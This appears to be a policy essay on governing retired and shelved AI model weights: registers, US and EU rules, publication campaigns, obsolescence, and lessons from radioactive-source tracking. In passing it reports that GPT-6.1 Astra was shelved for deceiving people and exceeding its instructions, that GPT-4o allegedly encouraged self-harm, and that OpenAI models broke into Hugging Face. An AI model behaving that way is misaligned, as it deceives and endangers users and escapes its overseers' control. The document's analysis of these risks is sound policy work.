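Under the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, organisations should keep an inventory of their AI systems (Govern 1.6) and have procedures for decommissioning them safely, without increasing risk or making the organisation less trustworthy (Govern 1.7). Both items apply to systems rather than weights, so a company could switch off a chatbot, remove it from the inventory and leave the weights on a server, and still believe that it had followed the guide.

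The European standards body ETSI is more specific in its baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223, which treats end of life as one of five phases and contains a principle on disposing of data and models. An organisation must securely delete the applicable data and configuration details when it decommissions a model, and must securely dispose of the model when it transfers ownership. If the sender kept no copy, a transfer of weights would resemble a transfer of caesium, and a register could follow it in the same way. But the wording on decommissioning doesn't clearly require the organisation to delete the weights, so a company could probably comply and still keep an archive. The standard also calls for an inventory of assets, which the organisation again keeps itself.

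### The bills in Congress

Three major frontier AI bills were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills and mentions no duty to list stored or retired models.

The *FRONTIER Act*, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, covers retired models indirectly. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes risks from storing a model. A large developer's safety framework would have to cover each of its frontier models, with no exception for retired ones, and explain how it secures nonpublic weights. An independent auditor would check compliance every year. Unauthorised access to weights would count as a critical safety incident even if it hurt nobody.

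The bill provides for a register of companies, not model weights. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would receive "incident reports and registrations", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a public registry of large developers that discloses their ultimate owners.

Three features of the July text would leave stored models out:

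- A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 for its largest Llama 3.1 model, so a closed model of that size would fall outside the bill. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it.
- The duties fall on whoever trained the model. An escrow agent, an outside evaluator or a company that bought the weights would have none.
- A developer counts as large only if it had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. If a company spent $1 billion a year, evenly, and stopped at the end of 2026, it would drop below the limit in February 2029 with all its models still in storage.

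Radioactive source rules avoid the last two problems because they apply to whoever holds the source.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July bill as pending in a House committee. Trahan has since produced a revised version, which Hashim and colleagues call the least prescriptive of the three bills.

Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This would do little about archived models, because developers wouldn't need approval for models they shelved without releasing or retired before the law took effect.

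The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. Those tests should catch a shelved model that staff want to use, but not necessarily one that sits idle. Evaluators already on site could easily check an archive too, if Congress gave them the job. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. The median model in Ku and Siddiqui's sample was retired less than 18 months after release, so many of today's models could be in storage before the evaluators arrive.

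Some outside checking may come sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a House draft from June would have had GAO audit the security measures protecting model weights.

### A sample register entry

None of these rules gives an outside body a list of stored models. The table shows what one entry might contain, next to the nearest equivalent for a radioactive source in the American tracking system. Alder Labs and its model are invented.

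| Field | Radioactive source | Sample entry for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Serial number | Alder 4, with a hash of the weights |
| Danger | Isotope and activity | Class B for cyberattacks, class C for biology; tested without refusals, 3 March 2027 |
| Variants | None | Released version; base model; version without refusals (deleted 20 April 2027); two adapters |
| Copies | Always one | Released version: sites 1 and 2. Base model: site 1 |
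| Custodian | Licensed holder | Alder Labs, with a named officer |
| Status | Not recorded | Retired 30 June 2027; dormant |
| Transfers | Sender and recipient both report | Copy of released version to an evaluator, 5 May 2027; evaluator confirmed deletion, 2 July 2027 |
| Last reconciliation | Every January | 14 January 2028: three copies listed, four found; staff deleted the extra one |
| Planned end state | Not recorded until disposal | Base model: delete when no model in development needs it. Released version: review in January 2033 |

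Copies of one model may differ in how their files are divided or encrypted, so Alder should compute the hash from the model's weights, in a fixed order and at a fixed precision. A thief could still change the hash by training the model for one more step, so the hash helps honest holders match their copies but won't reveal a disguised one.

The danger class is the hardest field to fill in, because weights have no equivalent of the D value. The European Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers for most of the main risks, but each company sets its own tiers. A regulator would need common classes. It would also need a date for each test result, since better testing may later show that a model is more capable than it seemed. Unlike radioactive sources, copies of a model kept together don't add up to a higher class, because two copies are no more capable than one.

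To leave out short-lived copies, a register might count only those that a company keeps for more than 30 days, and treat all the copies serving users at one site as a single entry. Deadlines could depend on the event:

- By the next business day: a transfer to another organisation, a theft or loss, publication of the weights, or deletion of the last copy.
- Within 30 days: retirement, a decision to shelve the model, or a change of custodian within the company.
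- Once a year: the number of copies at each site, after a search for unlisted ones.

### Objections

A list of dangerous models and their locations would be valuable to a spy. The regulator can reduce this risk by holding less information. In the sample entry, sites have numbers instead of addresses, and the list of devices stays in the company's own registry, where inspectors can consult it in person. A foreign intelligence service that stole the register would still learn which retired models are worth having and which of them are with an outside evaluator, whose security may be weaker than the developer's. This is a real risk, but it seems smaller than the risk of losing track of copies, because a capable state probably already knows which laboratories have the best models. The public could see only the model's name, its custodian and whether the weights still exist, which is what a researcher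 or a claimant's lawyer would want to know.

Small developers worry about paperwork. To address this, the FRONTIER Act bases duties on the developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), and the European Code lets smaller firms submit less detailed reports. But the holder's size is a poor guide to the danger of stored weights, since a three-person escrow firm could have a frontier model on a single drive. It makes more sense to base duties on the model's capability and keep the form short for everyone. A start-up whose models are all below the lowest class would then file nothing, and the escrow firm would fill in nine fields.

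The regulator may also lack the staff to check what companies submit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a plan for assessing models before release would be only as strong as the staffing and tools of CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. The title of one post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, expresses a similar doubt. However, registering models would take much less work than testing them. The institute counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each had 40 models worth registering, there would be about 200 entries, compared with about 80,000 Category 1 and 2 quantities of radioactive material in the United States. A handful of inspectors could visit every site each year. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that the government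 should do this kind of checking itself at first, because no independent private market for it exists yet.

The most serious objection is that a register misses the people who don't comply. Thieves won't register their copies, and even large companies may not report when they should. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The institute attributes this partly to uncertainty about what the law covers. That is a reason to define reportable events narrowly and exactly, as the American rules for radioactive sources do, because "we transferred a copy to another company" is less open to interpretation than "a serious incident occurred".

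A regulator needs a second source of information to detect deliberate concealment. A bill in an earlier U.S. Congress would have put frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power under the same oversight. With such records, a regulator could look for very large training runs that had produced no registered model. This would work for models that a company had hidden from the start, because a frontier run occupies thousands of processors for weeks. It wouldn't reveal a copy that someone made later, because copying a model takes only one drive. An American register also wouldn't cover laboratories abroad, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that governments still disagree on key definitions and scope.

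## The case for publishing surpassed models, and whether old models become harmless

Guarding, destroying and registering old models is worth the effort only if the models could still do harm. Some people doubt that most of them could. They argue that once anyone can download a better model, a developer might as well publish its retired one, or at least stop paying to protect it. A closed model is "surpassed" when it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

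If a company stops guarding a model's weights without publishing them, only thieves benefit, and the researchers and former users who want the model still can't get it. So if surpassed models are harmless, companies have more reason to publish them than to leave them unguarded.

### The Keep4o campaign

The best-known demand for publication comes from Keep4o, a movement of users who objected when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. On 7 October 2026 a supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI adopt an archive policy for retired models and release GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), reports that the proposal asks for the finished model only, without training data, training methods or internal tools. OpenAI wouldn't have to keep serving the model. BlueBeba also accuses the company of retiring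 GPT-4o as outdated while calling it valuable enough to withhold forever.

The comparison with a dish slightly understates what OpenAI would have to publish. The weights won't run without the model's architecture, which is part of the recipe. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition from February 2026, asks for both under a non-commercial research licence. OpenAI may have a good commercial reason to refuse if its current products still share that architecture.

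It is also unclear which version of GPT-4o to publish. In late July a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights group, asked for the March 2025 version. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI never gave developers a fixed copy of that version. OpenAI offered the model only under a name that switched to the newest version with each update, and the last fixed version dates from November 2024. The coalition argues that publication is safe because OpenAI's August 2024 safety report rated GPT-4o low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. But that report is seven months older than the version the coalition wants.

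Most supporters seem to want the service back more than they want the weights. By 11 October, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep GPT-4o available, while 472 had signed the February petition to publish it. As a fallback, the coalition asks OpenAI to promise not to delete the weights. 量子位 reports that OpenAI has not responded.

### What users and historians would gain

Wu collected 61,846 posts made with the campaign's hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, and used a small OpenAI model to sort them by theme, reason and demand. Supporters valued a way of interacting they had developed over long use, and many considered the newer models inadequate replacements. The hashtag selects for committed supporters, so the study doesn't measure how common these feelings are among ordinary users. Another petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, describes the model as a lifeline for neurodivergent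 people.

Publication would let historians and scientists use a model without the developer's permission, which an archive can't do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that people can run a downloaded model privately and adapt it, and that its developer can't change or withdraw it. This is why Facchini's 2025 audit can still be repeated on DeepSeek V3.1. Copies held by many people would also outlast the company.

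Few people could run GPT-4o at home, though. The neurodivergent users guess in their petition that it has 200 to 500 billion parameters. Even compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 100 to 250 GB, far more than an ordinary graphics card holds. Most users would again depend on a company to host the model, though they could switch to another one.

One popular argument for open models, that they improve security, gives little reason to publish old ones. A group of companies made the argument in a July 2026 letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to AskFuzz's *Microsoft, Nvidia urge US support for open AI models*, they argued that defenders need systems comparable to those attackers have. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against the break-in by OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight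 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But a defender who can already download GLM-5.2 has no use for a weaker model.

If a surpassed model is safe to publish because other models are better, then most practical reasons for wanting it also disappear. The remaining reasons are specific to that model, such as its place in history or the way it talks, and people can't tell from a general ranking whether those distinctive features are safe.

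### Companies that have published older models

Campaigners cite xAI as a precedent, but its record is mixed. It released Grok-1 in March 2024 under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows almost any use. The download was 318 GB, and the model probably needed about 320 GB of processor memory to run (Willison, 2024, *Grok-1 code and model weights release*).

Grok 2 followed in August 2025, a year after its launch, on stricter terms. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that research and non-commercial use are free, but that nobody may use the model to train other large models. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* records that xAI published only the finished weights, without the base model or the training code. That is enough for someone who wants to talk to Grok 2, but a historian studying how xAI built it would learn much less.

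Elon Musk said at the time that xAI would also open-source Grok 3 in about six months. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that he confirmed the plan with a "Yes" on X in February 2026, when the six months were up. About a year after the original promise, the model was apparently still unpublished, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion.

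Fear of misuse probably doesn't explain the delay, because by the promised date anyone could download a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, that scores higher than Grok 3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (148 versus 139). The research group Epoch AI calculates this index by combining many benchmarks into one score.

Other companies have published models without making a practice of publishing retired ones. Meta launched Muse Spark as a hosted service in April 2026 and released open weights under that name later that year, according to the forum post *Open source in the AI age*. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* lists GPT-2, the speech recogniser Whisper and the image model CLIP among the company's earlier open releases. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141 on Epoch's index, compared with about 129 for each of the three fixed versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI has thus already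 released the weights of a model that is more capable overall than GPT-4o, the model campaigners are asking for, although gpt-oss-120b handles only text and GPT-4o also handles speech and images.

### Publication cannot be undone

A developer that publishes a model can no longer watch for misuse, repair safeguards, choose who may use the model, or withdraw it. AISI calls the resulting risk persistent and irreversible for models with dangerous abilities. The companies behind the July letter concede that developers lose control of published weights. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* adds that people can remove a published model's safeguards with minimal effort, and that thousands of versions without safeguards already circulate.

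A company that waits to publish a model's weights can still do so later, but it can't recall copies it published too soon and may not even be able to trace them. Waiting has drawbacks, since users go without the model and the software that runs it ages. These drawbacks seem modest for a company that is keeping the weights anyway, so the people who want immediate publication should have to show that it is safe.

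Publishing weights could also create legal trouble for a company. If other courts follow the Munich ruling that Suno's models contained memorised songs, the company may be distributing every work its model has memorised.

### The European exemption

The European Code, by Samwald and colleagues, exempts surpassed models from its security rules. A thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. The Code doesn't go as far as the campaigners do, because it doesn't recommend publishing anything.

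This reasoning is about added risk, the extra harm that becomes possible if a model gets out, given what people can already download. Absolute risk is the harm people could do with the model if they had no other. Let *H*(*S*) be the expected harm when the set of models *S* is in circulation. For a model *m*:

Added risk = *H*(*S* and *m*) − *H*(*S*)

Absolute risk = *H*(*m* alone) − *H*(no models)

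If some model in *S* can do everything *m* can, at no greater cost, the added risk is close to zero, even if the absolute risk is large.

Elsewhere the Code uses a measure closer to absolute risk. Signatories define risk tiers by what a model can do, and they leave a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. But a model could be in a high tier and still be exempt from the security rules because another company has published something more capable. Whether signatories must guard a model therefore depends on what the least cautious developer in the world publishes. If DeepSeek, which has not signed the Code, published a very dangerous model, signatories could stop guarding all their less capable ones.

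The exemption also leaves open how to compare two models. A company could use an overall ranking or compare them ability by ability, and the results will often differ because few models are better than another at everything. Signatories are meant to read every commitment in light of the Code's aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which favours the stricter, ability-by-ability comparison. On that reading, a model that is weaker on average but stronger in biology still needs protection. The exemption does not specify how far ahead the downloadable model must be, or whether to test the archived model as customers used it or with its refusals removed.

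### How far open models trail closed ones

How soon a model qualifies for the exemption depends on the gap between open and closed models, which researchers usually express as a time lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines this lag as *D* − *T*, where *D* is an open model's release date and *T* is the date a closed model first reached the same score.

The lag in general ability has recently grown a little. Epoch AI put it at three months in October 2025, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts it at about four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for narrower skills.

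| Source and date | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability (GLM-5.2 only) | 3.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Long simulated cyberattacks (GLM-5.2 only) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
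| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

These figures describe the past. When GLM-5.2 came out, it scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb uses, matching a closed model 3.4 months older, but the best closed model at the time scored 60. Nothing guarantees that an open model will reach 60 within another 3.4 months. AISI likewise cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

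### Claude Opus 3 at retirement

Epoch AI's scores make it possible to check when open models overtook Claude Opus 3. The ranges show the uncertainty in each score.

| Model | Weights | Released | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | Closed | March 2024 | 127.0 | 124.3 to 131.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Downloadable | July 2024 | 129.1 | 126.5 to 133.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Downloadable | January 2025 | 139.9 | 137.4 to 145.2 |
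| Gemma 3 27B | Downloadable | March 2025 | 131.1 | 127.5 to 136.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Downloadable | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3 to 152.5 |

Llama 3.1 405B may have overtaken Opus 3 less than five months after Opus 3's launch, but their score ranges overlap so much that Opus 3 could still have been ahead. DeepSeek-R1 clearly overtook it in January 2025. When Anthropic retired Opus 3 a year later, DeepSeek-V3.2 led it by 19.5 points, more than twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Even Gemma 3, which compresses to about 14 GB and runs on a good home graphics card, had a higher central score than Opus 3.

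A thief would have gained almost nothing in general ability by stealing Opus 3, and Anthropic could probably have claimed the exemption. That doesn't settle whether Anthropic should publish the model, because attackers with the weights could search for weaknesses for as long as they liked and try them on newer Claude models, which may share some of the same training. Anthropic can judge how much training the models share much better than outsiders can.

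### GPT-6.1 Astra when shelved

GPT-6.1 Astra had almost certainly not been surpassed when OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In October, the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, was at the level closed models had reached in March or April.

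Suppose that GPT-6.1 Astra was level with the best closed models on the day OpenAI shelved it, and that the lags stay the same:

- General ability: 28 September 2026 + 4 months = late January 2027
- Cybersecurity: 28 September 2026 + 6 to 7 months = late March to late April 2027

The dates could easily be later, because OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra. But the gap between them still matters, because a company that used a general ranking could stop guarding the model in January, two or three months before open models matched it at cyberattacks.

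OpenAI shelved the model because it deceived people and went beyond its instructions, and it would still have these faults after January. Someone who ran a stolen copy as an agent could lose control of it whether or not a more capable model was available for download, so ranking models by capability doesn't measure this danger.

### Radioactive decay and obsolescence

The caesium source at Goiânia had 509 times the D value, the danger threshold for its isotope. It falls to that level after *n* half-lives:

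509 × (1/2)^*n* = 1

*n* = log₂ 509 ≈ 9

9 × 30 years = 270 years

Counting from the 1987 accident, that takes until about 2257, and even then the source could cause severe injury. Opus 3 lost its advantage over downloadable models in less than a year. On this comparison, old weights look like a much smaller problem than old caesium.

But decay and obsolescence reduce different kinds of risk. Decay reduces absolute risk, because the source gives off less radiation each year. An obsolete model can still do everything it could before. When a stronger model appears online, the old one adds little to the danger the public faces, but that danger may be greater than before.

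GLM-5.3 shows how much harm a model behind the frontier might do. Epoch AI reports that the model turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A closed model slightly weaker than GLM-5.3 would qualify for the European exemption, but it might be nearly as good at building such attacks.

### How an old model's risk can grow

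Falling costs raise absolute risk, because people who couldn't afford to misuse a model at its release may be able to later. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, September 2026). The cost of running an old model falls more slowly, because much of that saving comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing. A thief with an old model benefits only from cheaper processors and better software.

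The fall in costs is therefore mostly reassuring about added risk. AISI compared costs on tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time. At list prices, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's downloadable model cost $0.28. An attacker who could do the same job for a forty-fifth of the price would have little reason to steal Opus 4.5.

Further training can make an old model considerably more capable. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, scored 133 on Epoch AI's index. Less than a month later, DeepSeek had trained the same base model further to make R1, which scored 140. An updated R1 scored 142 in May 2025. Epoch's estimates imply that the first R1 took only about 6 per cent more computing than V3, and the update about 21 per cent more. The nine-point gain is slightly larger than the recent gap between the best open and closed models.

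An archived base model may thus be more useful than its old test scores indicate. New tools can also make a model more capable than its scores indicate, and AISI believes its own tests slightly underestimate open models because it didn't try to maximize their performance. All this raises absolute risk, but it raises added risk only if the archived model is a better starting point than the base models already online. That is unlikely for Opus 3 but quite possible for a model archived this year.

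Removing a model's refusals increases the harm an unskilled person could do with it, but adds little where stronger published models hardly refuse. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, mainly those that involved taking software apart to see how it works, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times. A stolen version of GPT-6.1 Astra without refusals would add more risk, because nobody could download an equivalent.

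The strongest evidence that releasing a surpassed model could add risk comes from specialist abilities. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that a single figure for the gap hides which abilities open models have matched. In AISI's tests, for example, DeepSeek V4-Pro was about as good on short cyber tasks as Opus 4.5, released five months before it. But on a long simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and wasn't the best closed model of its time. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open model for cyberattacks when it came out, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A retired model could have a similar advantage in a field where nobody has compared it with open models, and releasing it would then add a real danger despite its low overall rank.

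GPT-4o may be such a case, though not because of its technical abilities. In January 2026 the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged young people to kill themselves and had led adults to lose touch with reality. The organisation is involved in lawsuits against OpenAI, and it is unclear whether chatbots that have already been published are just as dangerous in this way. Neither Epoch's index nor the low-risk ratings the coalition cites would settle this, and the warmth that supporters want to preserve may have contributed to the harm. Wu records that from September 2025 OpenAI switched some emotional conversations from GPT-4o to another model, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. Many supporters resented this. A downloaded GPT-4o would have no such safeguard unless the person running it added one.

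## Whether registers stay accurate

If some old models stay dangerous, someone has to know where the copies are, and a register helps only if its entries match what custodians hold. Registers of radioactive sources have a mixed record. Sources still go missing every year, and GAO's investigators have repeatedly used false papers to persuade suppliers to sell them dangerous material. A register of weights would share most of the weaknesses behind these failures, and it would have one more because weights, unlike radioactive sources, can be copied.

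### What the loss figures count

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database holds 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. This total isn't the number of lost sources, because the database also covers smuggling, attempted sales, unauthorised disposal and the discovery of lost sources (IAEA, 2024). It also includes nuclear material and contaminated objects, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026).

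Few of the incidents look like deliberate trafficking. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* lists 359, nearly 8 per cent, as likely connected to trafficking or malicious use. Another 68 per cent probably had no such connection, and the remaining 24 per cent are undetermined. The IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* defines an incident as undetermined if the state's report contains too little information to decide, so fuller reports alone would shrink this group.

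Thefts and attempted thefts account for 730 incidents. Almost 55 per cent (about 400) happened during authorised transport, and in more than 59 per cent of those cases (roughly 240) nobody has recovered the material.

States reported 147 incidents in 2024, according to a summary by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. Twenty were thefts, and 18 of those involved weak industrial sources in Categories 4 and 5, which are unlikely to injure anyone permanently. Ten of these weak sources were still missing. The authorities recovered the stronger sources stolen in the other two thefts. But one incident of undetermined intent involved a Category 2 source that was still missing when the state reported it. In another, the source had decayed from Category 3 to Category 4 before the incident was reported, whereas a missing model's weights would not decay.

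According to Nuclear Engineering International, states report incidents voluntarily, and only participating states and some international organisations can see the data. In 2024, 32 of the 145 participating states submitted reports (UN News, 2025). The other 113 may have had no incidents, or they may have had incidents that they didn't notice or report.

American figures are just as hard to interpret. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) cites 4,512 "nuclear materials events" from 2011 to 2020, but these include leaks and radiation overexposures as well as losses. NRC officials also told GAO of 34 acts of theft, sabotage or vandalism since 1990 involving material the NRC calls high-risk (Categories 1 and 2). That count excludes losses through carelessness, which seem to be more common worldwide. Neither figure shows what share of sources owners lose each year.

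### Why better reporting can raise the count

A loss enters the statistics only if the owner notices it and then reports it:

Reported losses = actual losses × share noticed × share of those reported

Suppose owners lose 100 sources a year, notice 30 per cent of the losses and report half of those. The official figure is 15. A new law then requires yearly checks and prompt reports. Owners take more care and lose only 60 sources a year, but they now notice 90 per cent of the losses and report 90 per cent of those. The official figure more than triples, to about 49, even though actual losses have fallen by 40 per cent.

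Reports to the IAEA rose for about the first 15 years and have fluctuated around 180 a year since 2007, according to Physics Today. Better reporting or more losses could have caused the rise, and the totals don't show which. For the same reason, the fall from 168 incidents in 2023 to 147 in 2024 is not evidence that control improved.

In the first year of a register of model weights, companies would probably report an alarming number of unlisted copies, because they would be searching for them for the first time. A regulator should expect this and avoid punishing companies for it, since a fine for each copy reported would give their staff a reason to stop looking.

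### GAO's undercover tests

GAO has tested the American controls three times by posing as a buyer.

| Report | False identity | Papers shown to suppliers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Two companies that existed only on paper | A genuine licence, altered | Two suppliers agreed to ship devices that together exceeded the Category 3 limit |
| 2016 | Three companies with rented, empty premises | A genuine licence and an altered copy | Two suppliers were ready to deliver Category 3 sources that together made a Category 2 quantity |
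| 2022 | Shell companies | A forged licence | Two suppliers sold and shipped Category 3 quantities |

In the 2007 test, the NRC approved one company's application in four weeks without visiting the company. GAO then altered the licence to remove the limit on how much the company could buy. One supplier offered a discount for a bulk order. GAO withdrew the other application after a state examiner said she would visit the company's office, which didn't exist.

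The NRC had tightened its guidance shortly before that test. GAO marked its 2003 recommendation on checking applicants as implemented, citing the new guidance in a note dated 9 July 2007. Three days later, GAO told a Senate subcommittee that its investigators had obtained a licence anyway. Even an audit agency's record that a regulator has fixed a problem can be wrong if nobody has tested the fix.

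By the second test, regulators were visiting applicants. NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* reports that two of the three regulators visited the empty premises, found the safety facilities inadequate and did not issue a licence. The third regulator's official handed over the licence at the end of the visit, and the state later concluded that the official had not followed all its procedures.

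GAO ordered two sources, each just below the Category 2 threshold, so neither would have appeared in the national register. Their combined activity was nearly 20 times the D value, well inside Category 2. American security rules would apply to the pair if one site held both, according to the National Academies' *Managing the Risks and Benefits of Radioactive Sources* (2024).

For the 2022 test, GAO bypassed the regulators by forging a licence. The suppliers took payment and shipped the material, which investigators inspected on arrival and sent back. GAO didn't try to buy larger quantities, because sellers have to verify licences for those with the regulator. A separate attempt to buy from abroad failed when the seller checked the licence with the state that had supposedly issued it. No American rule required this check, and the seller lost a sale by making it.

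### The regulator's response

The NRC reacted quickly to the first two tests. In 2007 it suspended licensing while it looked for the cause, and announced that every new applicant for such material would get a visit or have to attend a meeting. After the second test, the state revoked the licence, and the NRC told states to stop assuming applicants were acting in good faith. These changes made it harder to get a genuine licence but did nothing to stop a supplier from accepting a forged one.

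The NRC has consistently argued that the danger is small. NRC (2007) compared the radiation from a bomb made with the devices in the first test to that from a CAT scan. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* says that death from a Category 3 source is unlikely, and that replacing about 20,000 paper licences would be impractical and too expensive. It also acknowledges that the tracking system would not have detected GAO's purchases.

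The NRC's policy is to judge sources by their effects on health, which leaves out clean-up and other costs. GAO's best counterexample is a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved less than a Category 3 quantity of caesium and led to $156 million in such costs.

In 2009, a two-to-two split among the commissioners blocked a staff proposal to add Category 3 sources to the register, and in 2024 they tied again, this time on licence checks. GAO records that by March 2026 the NRC had also postponed work on licences that are harder to forge. It planned to resume testing in the summer of 2026 and finish by the end of March 2027.

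### How registers go wrong

The simplest failure is a threshold set too high. A register that starts at Category 2 would have missed at least 18 of the 20 thefts in 2024, and GAO's second test shows how someone can assemble a larger quantity from purchases below the limit. A register of weights could fail similarly, because the files in a single copy are useful only together. If a company reports only transfers above 500 GB, someone could send an 810 GB model in two halves without triggering a report.

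Records also go wrong when nobody compares them with the objects. American licensees spend only about seven minutes on each report to the tracking system, based on the NRC estimate in PolicyRisk's *Government Asks* of 2,181 hours a year for 17,825 reports from 977 respondents. That time covers only the paperwork, and checking the sources themselves takes longer. A laboratory could similarly skip the physical check by reconciling its register with an internal database and never opening the archive.

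Frequent physical checks matter most when the thief works for the owner. The NRC, which now proposes to drop its weekly check on Category 2 material, says it introduced the check to limit how long an insider's misuse could go unnoticed. In April 2019, police in Arizona arrested a technician who had stolen three radiography devices from his workplace and, according to a court filing, meant to release the material at a shopping mall.

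A register can also accurately record a transfer to an impostor. In GAO's tests, controls worked when somebody checked with a person who had no interest in the sale, and failed when suppliers relied on the buyer's own papers. A laboratory that sends weights to an outside evaluator should therefore confirm the evaluator's authorisation with whoever issued it. Such checks matter more for weights than for radioactive sources, because an impostor can copy weights within hours and nobody can then take them back.

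The oldest holdings are often the hardest to record. Until the American tracking system was ready, the NRC relied on an interim database of the riskiest licensed sources, as GAO reported in 2008. A database of licensed sources can't include one that its owner never licensed or has forgotten. Delhi University's irradiator, for instance, had been in storage for 25 years before it was sold for scrap. A register of weights that began in 2027 would have to cover years of earlier files, including some whose creators have left the company. Companies can declare only what they know they have, so the register's first entries would probably be its least reliable.

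### Copies leave no gap

Owners of radioactive sources can calculate how many they should have:

Sources held = sources received − sources sent away or disposed of

If the register lists sixteen radioactive sources and staff count fifteen, one is missing. The next proper count after a theft should therefore reveal the loss.

A count of weights gives only a minimum. If staff find three copies, there could be ten more on machines that nobody searched. A thief who copies a model also leaves the original in place, so an inventory check that would expose the theft of a radioactive source can't expose the theft of weights, even if staff carry it out perfectly. To detect copying, a company needs logs or network alarms that record it as it happens, and someone to check them. A register with no reported thefts is therefore much weaker evidence that none occurred if it tracks weights than if it tracks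 caesium.

### What file fingerprints can identify

The sample register entry identifies a model by its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. Two files with matching hashes are almost certainly identical, but files with different hashes could be unrelated or differ by only one bit.

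This makes hashes excellent for detecting damage but poor for recognising altered versions of a model. The table compares hashing each file separately with hashing all the weights together, the method used in the sample entry.

| Change | Hash of each file | Hash of all the weights | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the files | Same | Same | None |
| Splitting the weights into different files | Different | Same | None |
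| Compressing from 16 bits to 8 | Different | Different | Usually small |
| Fine-tuning for one step | Different | Different | Usually very small |
| Renumbering the units in a layer | Different | Different | None, apart from rounding |
| Adding a separate adapter file | Same for the original files | Same for the original weights | Can be large |

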